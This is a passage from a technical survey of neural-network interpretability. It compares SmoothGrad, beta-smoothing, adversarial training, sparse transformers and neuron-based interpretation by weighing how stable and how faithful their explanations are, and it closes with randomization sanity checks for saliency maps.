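The surrogate f_σ is still tied to the model, because it averages the model's outputs over a cloud of noisy inputs. Its gradient is the rate at which that average would change if the whole cloud moved. SmoothGrad is therefore faithful to the model over a region of inputs, if the user cares about that region.

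For images, however, SmoothGrad with a typical noise setting of σ = 0.15 averages gradients from visibly grainy copies of the image, not from its immediate surroundings. A photo of 224 by 224 pixels, with three color values per pixel, has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. Changing one value across its full range moves the photo a distance of 1, while the noise moves nearly every copy about 0.15 × √150,528 ≈ 58. A network may handle such grainy photos differently from clean ones.

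### Proofs of a trade-off

Wang and colleagues proved that this blurring limits how much the map can change when the input changes. If the model's output always stays between −F and F, the SmoothGrad maps of two inputs differ by at most 2F/σ² times the distance between the inputs. Doubling the noise level σ cuts this limit to a quarter. For outputs between −1 and 1, two inputs 0.01 apart can have maps that differ by at most 2 when σ = 0.1 and at most 0.5 when σ = 0.2.

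The limit depends only on the output range and the noise level. It applies equally to a trained network, an untrained network and any other function with the same range, so reaching it is no evidence that a map is right.

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, were the first to prove that SmoothGrad trades faithfulness for stability. They consider models whose explanations change a lot under small, deliberately chosen changes to the input. They show that composing such a model with a kernel, a general form of blurring, makes its explanations strictly more stable but may make them less faithful. Their experiments on six explanation methods and four network architectures support the theory.

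Ye and Farnia studied stability to the training data instead, and bounded both sides of the trade-off. In their theory, someone swaps one training example for another and trains the network again. The stability error is the most that this swap can change a map's expected distance from the average map. For SmoothGrad, their bound on it is the plain gradient's bound multiplied by

(K/σ)^(1/(1 + βc)),

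where K depends on the sizes of the network's weights, β on how sharply the training loss curves, and c on the size of the training steps. More noise therefore lowers the bound. Ye and Farnia summarize this as an improvement by a factor of 1/σ, but the exponent is below 1, so the real gain is smaller. If βc = 1, doubling the noise divides the bound by about 1.4 rather than 2.

Their fidelity error is the distance between a model's smoothed map and its unsmoothed one, and they bound it by

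Λσ√m,

where m is the number of input values and Λ limits how fast the gradient can change. The reasoning is short. Noise moves the input by about σ√m, and over that distance the gradient can change by at most Λ times as much. More noise raises this bound.

Such a bound requires a gradient that doesn't jump, and the gradient of a ReLU jumps at zero. Just to the right of zero its slope is 1, but the average slope over a noisy neighborhood is about 0.5, however small the noise. The ResNets in Ye and Farnia's experiments use ReLU, so the theory describes them only loosely. The errors could also lie far below both upper bounds, so although the bounds move in opposite directions, the experiments have to show that the errors do too.

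### How much smoothing makes two models agree

Retraining a network for every swapped example would take too much computation, so Ye and Farnia trained pairs of networks on disjoint halves of a dataset. They used ResNet34 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 for ImageNet, with 500,000 images in each ImageNet half. As the noise grew, the two networks' maps moved steadily closer together, and each smoothed map moved steadily farther from its unsmoothed version.

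The first of these results is weaker than it looks because a plain distance, like max-sensitivity, also falls if smoothing merely shrinks the scores. Ye and Farnia also report two similarity measures. SSIM, a standard index of how alike two images look, is 1 for identical maps. Top-500 overlap compares the 500 highest-scoring pixels of each map, dividing the number of pixels in both sets by the number in either. Rescaling a map doesn't change which pixels score highest, so it doesn't affect this overlap. On these measures, smoothing helped most at a well-chosen noise level, and more noise was not always better.

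The table gives their results with σ at 15% of the pixel range and 100 noisy copies per image. Grad-CAM scores coarse regions of an image using one of the network's late layers. Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T are newer image networks.

| Difference between the two models | Map | SSIM, before and after smoothing | Top-500 overlap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data (both ResNet50) | Gradient | 0.163, 0.227 | 0.061, 0.122 |
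| Training data (both ResNet50) | Grad-CAM | 0.872, 0.846 | 0.110, 0.158 |
| Training recipe (both ResNet50) | Gradient | 0.150, 0.179 | 0.050, 0.092 |
| Architecture (ResNet50, Swin-T) | Gradient | 0.095, 0.140 | 0.025, 0.068 |
| Architecture (Swin-T, ConvNeXt-T) | Gradient | 0.201, 0.201 | 0.047, 0.100 |

Smoothing doubled the overlap for the two ResNet50s trained on different data, but only to 0.122, which means that the maps share about 109 of their top 500 pixels, up from about 57. Two random sets of 500 pixels would share about 5. The maps therefore overlap far more than chance would predict, but even after smoothing they differ on nearly four-fifths of their most important pixels.

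SSIM fell slightly only for Grad-CAM. Ye and Farnia attribute this to smoothing occasionally changing one map in a pair a lot while leaving the other mostly unchanged. Grad-CAM maps also have a very high SSIM before smoothing because they all consist of a few concentrated blocks. But their overlap is only 0.110, so the two networks often put their highest scores in different places.

The sine example suggests why smoothing makes different models' maps more alike. The functions x + 0.1 sin(50x) and x − 0.1 sin(50x) share a trend but have opposite ripples, and smoothing leaves only the trend. If networks trained on different data also share their broad behavior and differ in the details, their smoothed maps will mostly show what they have in common.

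Whether that is an improvement depends on the user's purpose. Ye and Farnia recommend stability for discovery and fidelity for debugging. They mention a study that used saliency maps to find the region of a retinal photograph associated with anemia. Those researchers wanted to learn about eyes, so a pattern that vanished when they retrained the network would have been of little use. In contrast, an engineer who wants to know why a particular network misclassified an image needs the details of that network, including any that other networks lack.

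### Fidelity to the gradient

A skeptic can object that part of this trade-off is true by definition. If fidelity means closeness to the unsmoothed map, that map has perfect fidelity, and any change to it counts as a loss, even an improvement. No explanation could then score higher than the plain gradient in the sine example, even for a step of 1, where the gradient's prediction is six times too large.

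Ye and Farnia state their definition openly. The same question applies to Tan and Tian's result. According to *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues, 2024), Tan and Tian's measure of faithfulness is equivalent to matching the gradient when the perturbations are Gaussian and similarity is measured by Euclidean distance.

The definition does not determine how large the loss is. In the sine example, the distance from the raw gradient is 5(1 − e^(−1250σ²)), which rises quickly and then levels off at 5, while Ye and Farnia's bound keeps growing with σ. Measuring this distance helps show how much fine structure a model has, but not whether that structure matters for the user's question. Yeh and colleagues scored maps on MNIST by the effects of actual changes to the input, and found a conflict between stability and faithfulness only with heavier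 smoothing.

The objection does not affect the blurred-model argument, which requires no definition of fidelity. SmoothGrad gives the gradient of f_σ whether or not f_σ is a good substitute for f. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends reporting the assumptions behind a map, such as which neighborhood counts as local. For SmoothGrad, that would mean reporting σ and the size of the changes the map is supposed to predict.

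### Manipulated maps and beta-smoothing

Security is another reason to smooth. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can make a saliency map look like almost anything without visibly changing the image. In one example, they altered a photo of a dog so that its map matched that of a cat. In another, they made the map display a message that it had been manipulated.

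The attacker searches for an altered image x′ that minimizes

‖φ(x′) − φ_target‖² + γ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²,

where f here stands for all the network's outputs. The first term pulls the map toward the target, and the second keeps the outputs where they were. The weight γ balances the two. The search uses gradient descent, which needs to know how the map changes with the image. For a ReLU network that derivative is zero almost everywhere, because the slope is constant between jumps. Dombrowski and colleagues got around this by replacing each ReLU during the search with softplus, a smooth approximation,

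softplus_β(u) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βu)),

which approaches ReLU as β grows. They then tested the altered image on the original ReLU network.

They ran the attack on the image classifier VGG-16, with 100 ImageNet images for each of six explanation methods. All six produced maps close to the target. The network's classification never changed, and the median change in its outputs was around 0.001.

When the attack targets a gradient map, the tool still computes the gradient correctly. The altered photo is a slightly different input, and the cat-shaped map is the network's exact gradient there. The map is faithful for infinitesimal changes to the input but gives little information about larger ones. This strengthens the case for smoothing, because a doctor reading such a map next to a scan is probably not asking about infinitesimal changes.

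Dombrowski and colleagues traced the vulnerability to curvature. They proved that between two inputs with the same output, the direction of a softplus network's gradient changes by at most βC times the distance between the inputs. C depends on the weights, and the distance is measured along a path of constant output. That path can be much longer than a straight line, so two nearly identical images can still have very different explanation maps. The bound shrinks as β decreases, which suggested a defense.

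The defense, beta-smoothing, computes the map from a copy of the network with the same weights but with softplus in place of ReLU. The original network still makes the predictions. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a softplus parameter β of about 1 works well. Lowering β on a manipulated image restored the original map, and attacks on the smoothed map were much less successful than attacks on the unsmoothed one. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 passes through the network instead of one. In Wang and colleagues' tests on three image datasets, SmoothGrad also withstood attacks better than the plain gradient on most measures.

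Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, for a network with a single layer, beta-smoothing is equivalent to SmoothGrad averaged over infinitely many copies of the input with nearly Gaussian noise added. For deeper networks, they observed only that the two methods produce similar-looking maps.

The surrogate in beta-smoothing is a network that anyone can run, and it can differ a good deal from the original. When a unit's input goes from −0.1 to 0.1, the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1. The slope of the softplus that replaces it goes from 0.27 to 0.73 with β = 10, and only from 0.475 to 0.525 with β = 1. A unit with an input of −0.1 contributes nothing to the original network's output, but with β = 1 nearly half of its weight enters the map. The map is harder to manipulate partly because it includes units that played no part in the decision.

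### Measuring the explanation gap

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, tried to measure how far the surrogates of different methods are from the model. They define the explanation gap between a model f and its surrogate f̃ as

G(f, f̃) = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx,

taken over the data. The gap for the plain gradient is zero by definition, because its surrogate is the model itself.

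For many methods nobody has written down the surrogate, so Mehrpanah and colleagues use a proxy for the gap. They treat a saliency map as an image and decompose it into waves, from low-frequency ones that make up broad patches to high-frequency ones that make up pixel-to-pixel speckle. The map's expected frequency is the average frequency of these waves, weighted by their power. The proxy is the difference in expected frequency between a method's map and the plain gradient map.

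Averaged over 1,000 images, SmoothGrad lowered the expected frequency by 27% in a plain convolutional network with ReLU, by 6% in ResNet50 and by less than 1% in a vision transformer. Grad-CAM lowered it by 25%, 49% and 18% in the same three networks. How much a method changes an explanation therefore depends heavily on the network, so a result for one architecture is weak evidence about another. Some methods don't smooth at all. For example, guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, raised the expected frequency in ResNet50.

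The proxy has a serious weakness as a measure of faithfulness. Shifting or rotating a map does not affect it, which Mehrpanah and colleagues list as an advantage. A gradient map turned upside down therefore has a gap of zero, although it assigns nearly every score to the wrong pixel. The proxy measures how much fine detail a method removed or added, so a small value does not show that the rest of the map is right.

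More importantly, Mehrpanah and colleagues argue, contrary to the idea behind SmoothGrad, that the speckle reflects sharp changes in the function the network computes, and that the network relies on these changes for its predictions. Their theorem links frequency across the pixels of a map to frequency across the values of an input, for data such as images, where neighboring pixels are strongly correlated. On this account, a smoothing method hides something true about the network. Even so, some sharp changes can be too small to alter the predicted class.

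### Choosing the trade-off directly

If stability and faithfulness conflict, a user might want to set the balance between them. Tadesse and colleagues found that SmoothGrad's noise level, which seems to offer this control, is unreliable. They computed explanations for functions of three variables at a grid of points. They measured faithfulness by closeness to the gradient, and stability by the average difference between explanations at different points. For a sum of cubes, raising the noise made the explanations less faithful and no more stable. For a sum of exponentials, it could make them both less faithful and less stable.

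Both results follow from the formula for the blurred model. The slope of x³ is 3x², and SmoothGrad returns 3x² + 3σ². The noise adds the same amount everywhere, so the scores move away from the gradient but the differences between points don't change. The slope of e^x is e^x, and SmoothGrad returns e^(σ²/2) e^x. With σ = 1, this multiplies both the scores and the differences between them by 1.65. Wang and colleagues' guarantee does not apply because neither function has a bounded output. These examples show that blurring stabilizes a gradient by flattening ripples and kinks, and that it has little to flatten in a function that keeps getting steeper.

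Tadesse and colleagues propose to skip the blurring and optimize the explanation itself. For faithfulness and stability, their method finds the explanations E that minimize

λ_F Σ ‖E(x) − ∇f(x)‖² + λ_R Σ ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖² s(x, x′).

The first sum runs over inputs and the second over pairs of inputs, where s measures how similar the inputs in a pair are. The user chooses the weights λ_F and λ_R.

For example, the sine function has slope 6 at x = 0 and −4 at x = π/50, about 0.063. If this pair is counted once, with s = 1, the best scores at λ_R = 0 are the gradients themselves, 6 and −4. With equal weights, they are 2.67 and −0.67. As λ_R grows relative to λ_F, both scores approach 1, which is the average of the two gradients and also the slope of the underlying line. The weights show how much closeness to the gradient the user gives up, which σ does not.

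In their experiments on simple functions, this method covered the full range of best possible trade-offs more consistently than SmoothGrad and three other methods. Further terms can reward other properties, such as similar scores for neighboring pixels in one map. Tadesse and colleagues point out that calling a map "noisy" can mean either that it changes from one input to the next or that it looks speckled. On a sample image with ResNet-50, they found that SmoothGrad helped only with the changes between inputs. This fits the small drop in expected frequency that Mehrpanah and colleagues measured for the same architecture.

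The method can be slow because some combinations of properties require solving a large optimization problem. Its main version also defines faithfulness as closeness to the gradient, so it has the same built-in bias toward infinitesimal steps as the measures of Ye and Farnia. When the inputs are known in advance, users can instead require the sum of each score times its input value to reproduce the model's output.

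Some evidence suggests that people need different balances of faithfulness and stability for different tasks. Tadesse and colleagues cite experiments in which people were better at auditing a model for compliance when explanations were more faithful, but better at reasoning about "what if" questions when explanations were more stable. A "what if" question usually concerns a sizable change to the input, and in the sine example the smoothed slope gives better predictions for such changes than the exact slope does.

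## The case for changing the model instead of the explanation

Smoothing an unstable saliency map replaces the model's exact gradient with a surrogate's steadier one. Supporters of the third view attribute the instability to training, which optimizes a model for correct outputs but leaves its gradients and internal representations largely unconstrained. They propose to avoid the tradeoff by training the model differently, so that its exact explanation is already stable.

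### Models that agree on outputs and differ inside

Srinivas argues in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals* that a model's internals are a poor basis for interpretation because very different internals can produce the same behavior. Two models can give the same predictions at infinitely many points and still have very different gradients. For example, the functions x and x − sin(2πx)/π are equal at every whole number, but their slopes there are 1 and −1. Both would fit training data made up of whole numbers equally well, but their saliency maps would have opposite signs at those points.

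Internal representations are just as loosely determined. Suppose one layer produces an activation vector h and the next multiplies it by a matrix W. Replace h with Mh, where M is any invertible matrix, and W with WM⁻¹. The result is

WM⁻¹Mh = Wh,

so the model behaves exactly as before. If the first entry of h tracked whether a noun was plural and the second whether a verb was in the past tense, the new entries could be the sum and difference of the two. A linear probe fitted to the new activations could make the same predictions as before, but its direction would be different.

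Real networks have less freedom than this where they apply a ReLU, because a ReLU acts on each entry separately. Only reordering the entries or multiplying them by positive numbers has the same effect before the ReLU as after it. Some researchers therefore expect features to line up with individual neurons. Srinivas considers such alignment an accident of training and thinks interpretability should not depend on it.

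A commenter on Srinivas's essay replied that the real concern is models that agree on nearly all inputs of interest. In the commenter's view, gradients partly measure how a model responds to changes that never occur in real data, such as arbitrary pixel noise. The model's response to those changes can shift without anyone noticing.

Suppose two pixels have the same value in every real image. The models x₁ + x₂ and 11x₁ − 9x₂ then agree on all real images, but their gradients are (1, 1) and (11, −9). Both models have slope 2 when the pixels rise together, as they do in real images. The models differ only on images that never occur, so a user might reasonably ignore the difference. But it still affects the saliency map, where the scores 11 and −9 mostly reflect how the second model responds when the two pixels differ.

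Regularization can remove this ambiguity. In this example, a penalty on w₁² + w₂² selects (1, 1) from all the linear models that fit the data. For gradients, Srinivas similarly recommends training models to be robust and as smooth as possible. Srinivas considers it an open question which regularizers would do the same for internal representations.

### Adversarial training

The standard way to make an image classifier robust is adversarial training. For each image x with label y, the training procedure searches for the small change δ that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the altered image:

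min over θ of E[max L(x + δ, y; θ)], where no entry of δ is larger than ε.

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (*SAM*, 2020) compared two ordinary ImageNet classifiers with adversarially trained versions of the same networks, using 1,735 images that all four classified correctly. They added noise to each image and compared the gradient maps from before and after. The rank correlation between the two maps was about 36 times as high for the adversarially trained classifiers as for the ordinary ones. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the ordinary classifiers' two maps must have been nearly unrelated.

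The robust classifiers' explanations also depended less on the tool's hyperparameters. Going from 50 to 800 noisy copies in SmoothGrad changed the ordinary ResNet-50's maps over five times as much as the robust version's. Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern for a method that searches for the smallest blur that hides an object from the classifier. In an example they chose to show the difference, maps made with different blur radii had an SSIM of 0.27 for the ordinary network and 0.85 for the robust one. But the robust networks were less accurate, at 56.3% instead of 75.6% for ResNet-50 and 50.9% instead of 68.9% for GoogLeNet.

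Tan and Tian later proved that robust models give robust explanations, and Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, offer a short derivation for a model with one layer, f(x) = H(w·x). Its gradient is H′(w·x)w. Between inputs x and x′, the factor H′ can change by at most its steepest slope, sup|H″|, times the change in w·x, and w·x can change by at most ‖w‖‖x′ − x‖. Therefore

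‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ ≤ sup|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖.

Lower curvature or smaller weights make the map more stable, and halving every weight cuts the bound to a quarter. But every gradient of this model is a multiple of w, so the relative importance of its pixels is the same for every image. The bound therefore covers only changes in the overall size or sign of the map, whereas users of deep networks mostly worry that different pixels will stand out each time.

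Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, showed that low curvature is not enough to keep the ranking of pixels stable. If two pixels score 0.50 and 0.49, a change of 0.02 can swap them, whereas scores of 0.9 and 0.1 would survive it. Their training loss therefore also rewards large gaps between the k highest scores and the rest:

L = L_class − λ₁ Σ (φᵢ − φⱼ) + λ₂ ‖∇²f(x)‖.

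L_class is the usual classification loss, i runs over the top k pixels, j runs over the others, and the last term penalizes curvature. Chen and colleagues proved that minimizing this loss is equivalent to a form of adversarial training against attacks on the ranking, but without the computationally demanding search for an attack at each step. If a classifier relies about equally on two pixels, an accurate map shows a near tie, and the gap term can remove that tie only by making the classifier rely on one more than the other.

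### What adversarial training does to saliency maps

Bhusal and colleagues trained three classifiers on each of three datasets: Fashion-MNIST (small grayscale pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes). One was trained normally, one adversarially, and one adversarially with an added smoothing block. The block works on feature maps, the grids of activations inside an image network. It blurs each map, mixes the blurred maps using learned weights, and adds the result to the originals. Unlike SmoothGrad's noise, this blur is part of the network that makes the predictions, so the gradient map is exact for that network.

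They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels have equal scores and close to 1 if a single pixel has nearly all of the total. They measured stability to the input with the SSIM between the maps of clean and noisy images. They also measured "relative output stability", which is the largest ratio of the relative change in the map to the change in the model's class scores among nearby images with the same predicted class. Despite the name, lower values are better. The table gives results for gradient maps.

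| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, sparsity | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST, relative output stability (low is good) | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10, sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10, relative output stability (low is good) | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
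| ImageNette, accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| ImageNette, sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| ImageNette, relative output stability (low is good) | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps much sparser on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but barely sparser on ImageNette. It also did little for robustness there, raising accuracy on attacked images only from 1.6% to 12.2%. On all three datasets, it made the maps more stable to input noise, and smoothing made them even more stable.

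Relative output stability got worse on all three datasets. The smoothing block undid about 65% of this loss on Fashion-MNIST and 79% on ImageNette, but only about 5% on CIFAR-10. Replacing the Gaussian blur with a median filter gave better scores than ordinary training on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette. But on Fashion-MNIST, the same filter worsened the score for integrated gradients maps from 9.19 to 11.94. Smoothing inside the network helps in many cases, but the best filter depends on the dataset and the explanation method.

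The measure may exaggerate the harm from adversarial training. It divides by the change in the class scores, which adversarial training is designed to reduce. If training halved the change in the map and cut the change in the class scores to a third, the result would be 50% worse even though the map had become more stable. The measure also divides each pixel's change by its original score. A sparse map has many scores near zero, so even tiny changes to them count as large.

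Bhusal and colleagues tested faithfulness by removing the highest-scoring pixels and measuring the damage to the prediction. The gradient maps did about as well after adversarial training as before, and slightly better with smoothing. On CIFAR-10, for example, the scores were 0.20, 0.23 and 0.24, where higher is better. This test checks each map only against its own classifier, so it does not show that the robust classifier's map accurately explains the ordinary one.

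In one study, 65 graduate students rated whether a map made them trust the classification. The average rating was 2.02 out of 5 for ordinary training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with smoothing. But the classifiers they trusted more were about 10 percentage points less accurate, so clear-looking maps could mislead someone deciding whether to rely on a classifier.

### Sparse language models

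Researchers hope that sparser language models will have circuits simple enough to read directly. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they set most of the weights in every matrix to zero, keeping only the largest. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

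They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. To do this, they froze as many of the model's parts as possible at their average activations while keeping the loss on the task low. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss. Deleting only a circuit's few parts severely damaged performance on the task.

One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit uses only nine weights and works as follows:

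1. Early in the model, one neuron becomes active on any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.
3. The sign of that value determines which mark the model predicts.

Another circuit determines whether a nested list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause a mistake, and the complete model did fail on long lists. This correct prediction about inputs outside the original task is stronger evidence of faithfulness than a readable diagram.

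*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the same approach to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

The main drawback is reduced capability. For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits simpler but predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves both, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

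In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. Their main model, trained on simple children's stories, has five layers with 8,192 neurons each, but only the 8 most active neurons in a layer can fire at once. To measure how interpretable the neurons are, they had a language model describe each one from the texts that activate it most, then use the description to guess which new texts would activate it. The guesses were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for random guessing. For 14 of 15 further prompts, they found a small circuit that gave the correct next word at least 95% of the probability it had in the full model. The median circuit had 12 neurons.

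With this kind of sparsity, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 raises the loss by only about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times as wide cancels the increase, according to a formula that Korznikov and colleagues fitted to 35 models. The sparse models compare less well with a fully dense model, which reached the same loss with only 1,024 neurons per layer. All these results come from very small models.

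Researchers can also use a model with known parts to test interpretability tools. In this model, each layer of neurons outputs a sum of at most eight fixed vectors, which is the form SAEs assume. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on one layer's output, giving it the correct dictionary size and number of active latents, but the average cosine similarity between the true vectors and their closest latents was only 0.465. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, scored 0.709, and reading the neurons directly avoids the errors of both tools.

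Sparse training does not remove every source of instability. All 35 models use the same seed and training data order, so these experiments do not show whether another training run would produce the same neurons.

### From the new model back to the old one

An exact explanation of a retrained model may not be true of the model it replaced. In the example with two equal pixels, suppose the old model is 11x₁ − 9x₂ and retraining gives x₁ + x₂. If a faulty camera produces an image with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the old model outputs 11 and the new one outputs 1. The new model's gradient, (1, 1), is exact and stable, but it doesn't explain why the old model output 11.

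The two kinds of explanation can also look misleadingly alike. As Bansal and colleagues added more noisy copies to SmoothGrad, the ordinary ResNet-50's maps grew more similar to the robust version's plain gradient, with SSIM rising by up to about 40% on average. Guided backpropagation also raised the average similarity, from 0.239 to 0.377. Part of the increase may reflect less speckle in both maps. A user who sees a clean map of the ordinary network might still conclude that it works like the robust one, although their accuracies differ by 19 points.

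If the new model can replace the old one in practice, this objection no longer applies, and the question is whether the stable explanation is worth the lost accuracy and extra computation. For a model already in use, Gao and colleagues propose training a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. The training penalizes translation errors, as well as differences between the original model's predictions and those made by a mixture of sparse and dense layers. But the sparse model is then a surrogate, and each bridge is a kind of SAE, with its own training and reconstruction error. The approach therefore brings back the problems that changing the model was supposed to avoid, and the results so far are preliminary.

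A safer approach is to treat what researchers learn from the new model as a hypothesis about the old one. Gao and colleagues, for example, discovered the weakness on long lists by reading a sparse circuit, then tested dense models of similar capability and found that they failed in the same way.

### The return to individual neurons

Retraining would be less necessary if the neurons of ordinary models were already understandable. Many researchers turned to SAEs because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated inputs, but in late 2026 several research teams argued that this switch had been a mistake.

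In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls these figures rough because they depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as a single job.

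Cammarata also has evidence that changing a model can make it easier to interpret with few drawbacks. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image network, were easy to interpret. After changes to the architecture, 99% to 100% of them were, although the network's size and training data stayed the same. Unlike adversarial training, these changes had been developed to help deep layers learn.

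*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written in a fellowship program at Anthropic, looks at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John", as in John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once.

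A model's weights determine its neurons, so there is no dictionary to train and no tool seed to vary. Retraining the model can still produce different neurons, and people still need descriptions of what each one does. Those descriptions can change with the texts used to write them, so some of the instability moves from the dictionary to the descriptions.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested such descriptions on a larger Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Given only a neuron's description, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This undid 73% of the damage that a replacement could have undone.

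Relying on neurons can also reduce performance. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons required no training or labels, but they usually did worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

Even if each neuron is understandable, a complete explanation of one prediction may involve too many of them. Tigges and colleagues studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or part of one) to a few of its many sub-networks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those sub-networks raised the loss by only 2.9%. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models needed when the same rise in loss was allowed. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5%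 in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

The neurons are also only one part of a language model. Between layers, information travels in the residual stream, a vector to which each layer adds its output. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to compress extra features into this stream, but not into the neurons, by using nearly perpendicular directions. No ReLU acts directly on the stream, so its coordinates have no special status. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting the surrounding weights to compensate would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The ambiguity that Srinivas describes would therefore remain in the stream even if every neuron had one clear function.

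## Whether a stable explanation still depends on what the model learned

An explanation can be stable because it has little to do with the model. If a tool traced the outlines in a photo and presented them as a saliency map, adding faint noise to the photo would barely change the map, and retraining the network would not change it at all.

Randomization tests can show whether a stable explanation depends on what the model learned. The experimenter randomizes something the explanation should depend on, such as the model's learned weights, and runs the explanation tool again. If the explanation stays the same, its stability is not evidence of faithfulness.

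### Randomizing weights and labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran the best-known tests of this kind. They used Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They randomized these in three ways:

- In cascading randomization, they replaced the weights nearest the output with random numbers, then those in the layer below, and so on until no learned weights remained. For Inception v3 this took 17 steps.
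- In layer-by-layer randomization, they replaced the weights of one layer at a time and kept the learned weights everywhere else.
- In label randomization, they shuffled the training labels of the smaller networks' datasets and trained new networks until they had memorized over 95% of the wrong labels. On new images, such a network does no better than guessing.

Adebayo and colleagues compared each method's maps before and after randomizing the network's weights, using visual inspection, SSIM and rank correlation, among other measures. They counted gradients and Grad-CAM as passing because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, failed because their maps stayed the same however many layers had random weights. For an X-ray from a contest on estimating children's ages from their bones, the guided backpropagation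 map from the trained network was virtually indistinguishable from the map for the same network with random weights.

A map that stays the same when a network's weights change is unsuitable for some uses, such as looking for a fault in the network. Adebayo and colleagues add that it may still reveal something about the network's architecture.

Whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the measure. By SSIM, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. This may be because Grad-CAM maps are blocky, which also raised their SSIM in Ye and Farnia's experiments.

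Like plain gradient maps, SmoothGrad maps changed substantially when the network was trained on random labels. Averaging gradients therefore does not by itself make a map independent of what the network learned. This is probably because the blurred model f_σ averages the network's outputs, so it generally changes when they do.

But passing does not settle whether f_σ is a good substitute for f. With σ = 0.1, SmoothGrad would pass a test that replaced x + 0.1 sin(50x) with −2x, because the slope it gives would change from 1 to −2. Yet it cannot distinguish x + 0.1 sin(50x) from x − 0.1 sin(50x).

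### Why a random network can produce a plausible map

Adebayo and colleagues also compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. The maps looked strikingly similar to the detector's output, especially those from guided backpropagation. The researchers warn that confirmation bias may lead a person who sees a bird's outline in a map to conclude that the network recognized the bird by its shape.

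"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" analyzes a very simple network to show how edges get into a map. The network slides one small filter across the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. For a one-dimensional example, suppose a row of six pixels has values 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, and the filter multiplies the left pixel of each neighboring pair by −2 and the right pixel by 1. The result is negative wherever the two pixels are equal, so the ReLU outputs zero there. Only the pair at the edge, (1, 3), gives a positive value. The gradient is −2 and 1 at the two pixels beside the edge, and 0 everywhere else.

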